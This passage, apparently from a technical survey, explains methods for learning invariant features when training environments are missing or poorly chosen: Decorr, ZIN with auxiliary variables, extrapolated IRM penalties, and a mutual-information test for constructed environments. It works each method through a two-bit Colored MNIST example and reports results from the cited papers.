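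The Colored MNIST result depends on the lower label noise. With 10 per cent of labels flipped, the digit is more reliable than the colour, which also explains why EIIL does so badly. Suppose the two-bit model is split so that the bits are uncorrelated in one environment and always equal in the other. The average label then differs between the environments by 0.37 for a given digit and 0.59 for a given colour, so the digit looks more stable. With the original 25 per cent noise, the differences are 0.60 for the digit and 0.29 for the colour, so the colour looks more stable. Decorr seems to favour whichever feature is more reliable in the pooled data, which may not be the invariant one.

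More environments also mean fewer examples in each. *Coping with Change* (2023) tested Decorr on recognising closely related categories of images. Accuracy fell from 90.84 to 90.20 per cent as the number of environments rose from two to six, and the paper suggests that IRM had too few images per environment to learn the invariant features.

### Information from outside the inputs and labels

Lin and colleagues propose to supply the missing information through an auxiliary variable $Z$, such as when or where someone took a picture. Their method, ZIN, learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that assigns examples to environments. It chooses the assignment for which using a separate classifier in each environment improves most on a shared classifier, while the model learns features that keep this improvement small.

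Two conditions make this work. Let $H(Y\mid A)$ be the lowest loss achievable when predicting the label from $A$, and let $X_v$ be the invariant features. For every possible split, knowing the environment must add nothing to them:

$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z)) = H(Y\mid X_v).$$

And for each spurious feature $X_s^k$, there must be some split for which knowing the environment does help:

$$H(Y\mid X_s^k) - H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 .$$

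Given some further assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN succeeds if and only if both conditions hold. They also show that the first condition fails if the split can depend freely on the label. For example, putting all cows in one environment and all camels in another would make even the animal's shape look unstable.

If the table of 4,000 examples included time stamps, a user could check whether the colour or the digit became less reliable over time, but would still have to know that time affects the label only through the invariant features. In a land-cover experiment, ZIN was less accurate when the auxiliary variable was poorly chosen. Models trained on satellite data from other continents were tested on data from Africa. ZIN's accuracy was 66.1 per cent with location as the auxiliary variable, but 62.5 with climate, which itself helps to predict land cover and so violates the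 first condition. EIIL, with no auxiliary variable, reached 64.8, and ERM reached 58.3.

The auxiliary variable must also carry enough information. On CelebA, the task was to recognise smiling when gender was the spurious feature. With one auxiliary annotation, such as whether the person looked young, ZIN's worst accuracy was 47.6 per cent, the same as ERM's. With seven annotations, it rose to 67.3 per cent, while IRM with environments based on gender reached 75.0 per cent.

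*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* claims to need no auxiliary variable. It splits the data by attributes that are independent of the label and proves that this works under conditions on the causal graph. The proof is compatible with the impossibility result because the causal conditions supply the extra information. In the two-bit data, neither bit is independent of the label, so the method would have no attribute to split by.

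Assuming that some invariant feature exists is not enough to identify that feature, because both histories in the table satisfy the assumption, one with the digit and the other with the colour. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) states this assumption and uses it to motivate diverse environments, though its performance guarantees don't rely on it.

### Extrapolating beyond the observed environments

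Yoshida and Slavakis, in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, start from environments that are already labelled but few and similar. They prove that if a model's total training loss is at most $\delta$, its IRMv1 penalty in each training environment is at most $2L\delta$. This penalty is the squared slope of the loss with respect to a scalar that multiplies the model's output, and $L$ limits how fast the slope changes with that scalar. A spurious feature that gives a low loss in similar environments therefore also gives a low penalty.

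Their remedy extends the V-REx paper's idea of combining environments with weights that add up to 1 but may be negative. If the colour's error rates are 0.1 and 0.2, weights of $-1$ and 2 imitate an environment with an error rate of 0.3. The digit's error rate stays at 0.25, because $2\times0.25-0.25=0.25$.

This arithmetic works for any average over examples. The IRMv1 penalty squares an average, so Yoshida and Slavakis replace it with an average of squares:

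$$J_e(\Phi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,\ell(w\cdot\Phi(X^e),Y^e)\big|^2\Big].$$

One version of their method then penalises the worst combination,

$$\max_{\alpha}\sum_e \alpha_e J_e(\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_e\alpha_e=1,\ \ \alpha_e\ge\alpha_{\min},$$

where a negative $\alpha_{\min}$ allows extrapolation. Another version adds up the $J_e$ and penalises their variance.

In the two-bit model, $J$ for the colour-only predictor is 0.18 in one environment and 0.32 in the other, and extrapolating with $\alpha_{\min}=-1$ gives a penalty of 0.46. The digit-only predictor's penalty is 0.19 with or without extrapolation, so extrapolating widens the gap between the two predictors. But the digit-only predictor, which is the right one, now has a nonzero penalty, while predicting zero for every input has no penalty, so a large penalty weight could again cause a collapse.

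Yoshida and Slavakis report better accuracy and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right) than other IRM variants on synthetic data and four image datasets. The method makes more use of differences between observed environments but can't create them, because with a single environment the only allowed weight is 1, and combining identical environments gives the same environment again. Like the IRMv1 penalty, the extrapolated penalty vanishes under squared loss when a model fits every training example exactly. Any gains with very large networks probably depend on how the penalty affects training before that point.

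### Predicting the environment from the inputs

In *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) test constructed environments. They generate synthetic training data for industrial sensor tasks and guide the generator with a model that has a V-REx-style penalty. They argue that this penalty can have an effect only if the inputs help to predict the environment. They therefore measure the mutual information between the environment and each input feature, which is zero if the two are independent, and require the highest value to be at least 0.05 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information).

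All four of their datasets pass easily, with values from 0.396 to 0.626. For the simulated jet engines, the environments are known operating conditions, and for the gas sensors, they are known recording batches. For the truck failures, which scored lowest, they created environments by clustering the errors of a preliminary classifier. For MetroPT-3, a set of readings from a metro train, they clustered the inputs. That dataset scored highest, but clusters of the inputs are bound to be predictable from the inputs.

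The test can also reject environments that work. In the two-bit model, each bit is $+1$ half the time in both environments, so each bit's mutual information with the environment is zero. IRM and V-REx still find the digit, because the relation between colour and label changes across environments. With small samples, environments can also pass the test by chance. For one feature sorted into ten bins, three environments and 50 examples, the usual histogram estimate of mutual information averages about 0.18 nats even when the feature and the environment are unrelated.

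Cao and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty. On the jet-engine data, the typical prediction error fell from 111.5 without the penalty to 107.6 at the best setting, a drop of about four times the variation between runs. The penalty therefore had an effect, but the environments in that data came from recorded operating conditions. On MetroPT-3, the error fell from 0.58 to between 0.48 and 0.51 at several settings but hardly changed at another, and runs varied by about 0.03. Cao and colleagues say that their method assumes identifiable domain features, and they leave finding invariance without such guidance to future work.
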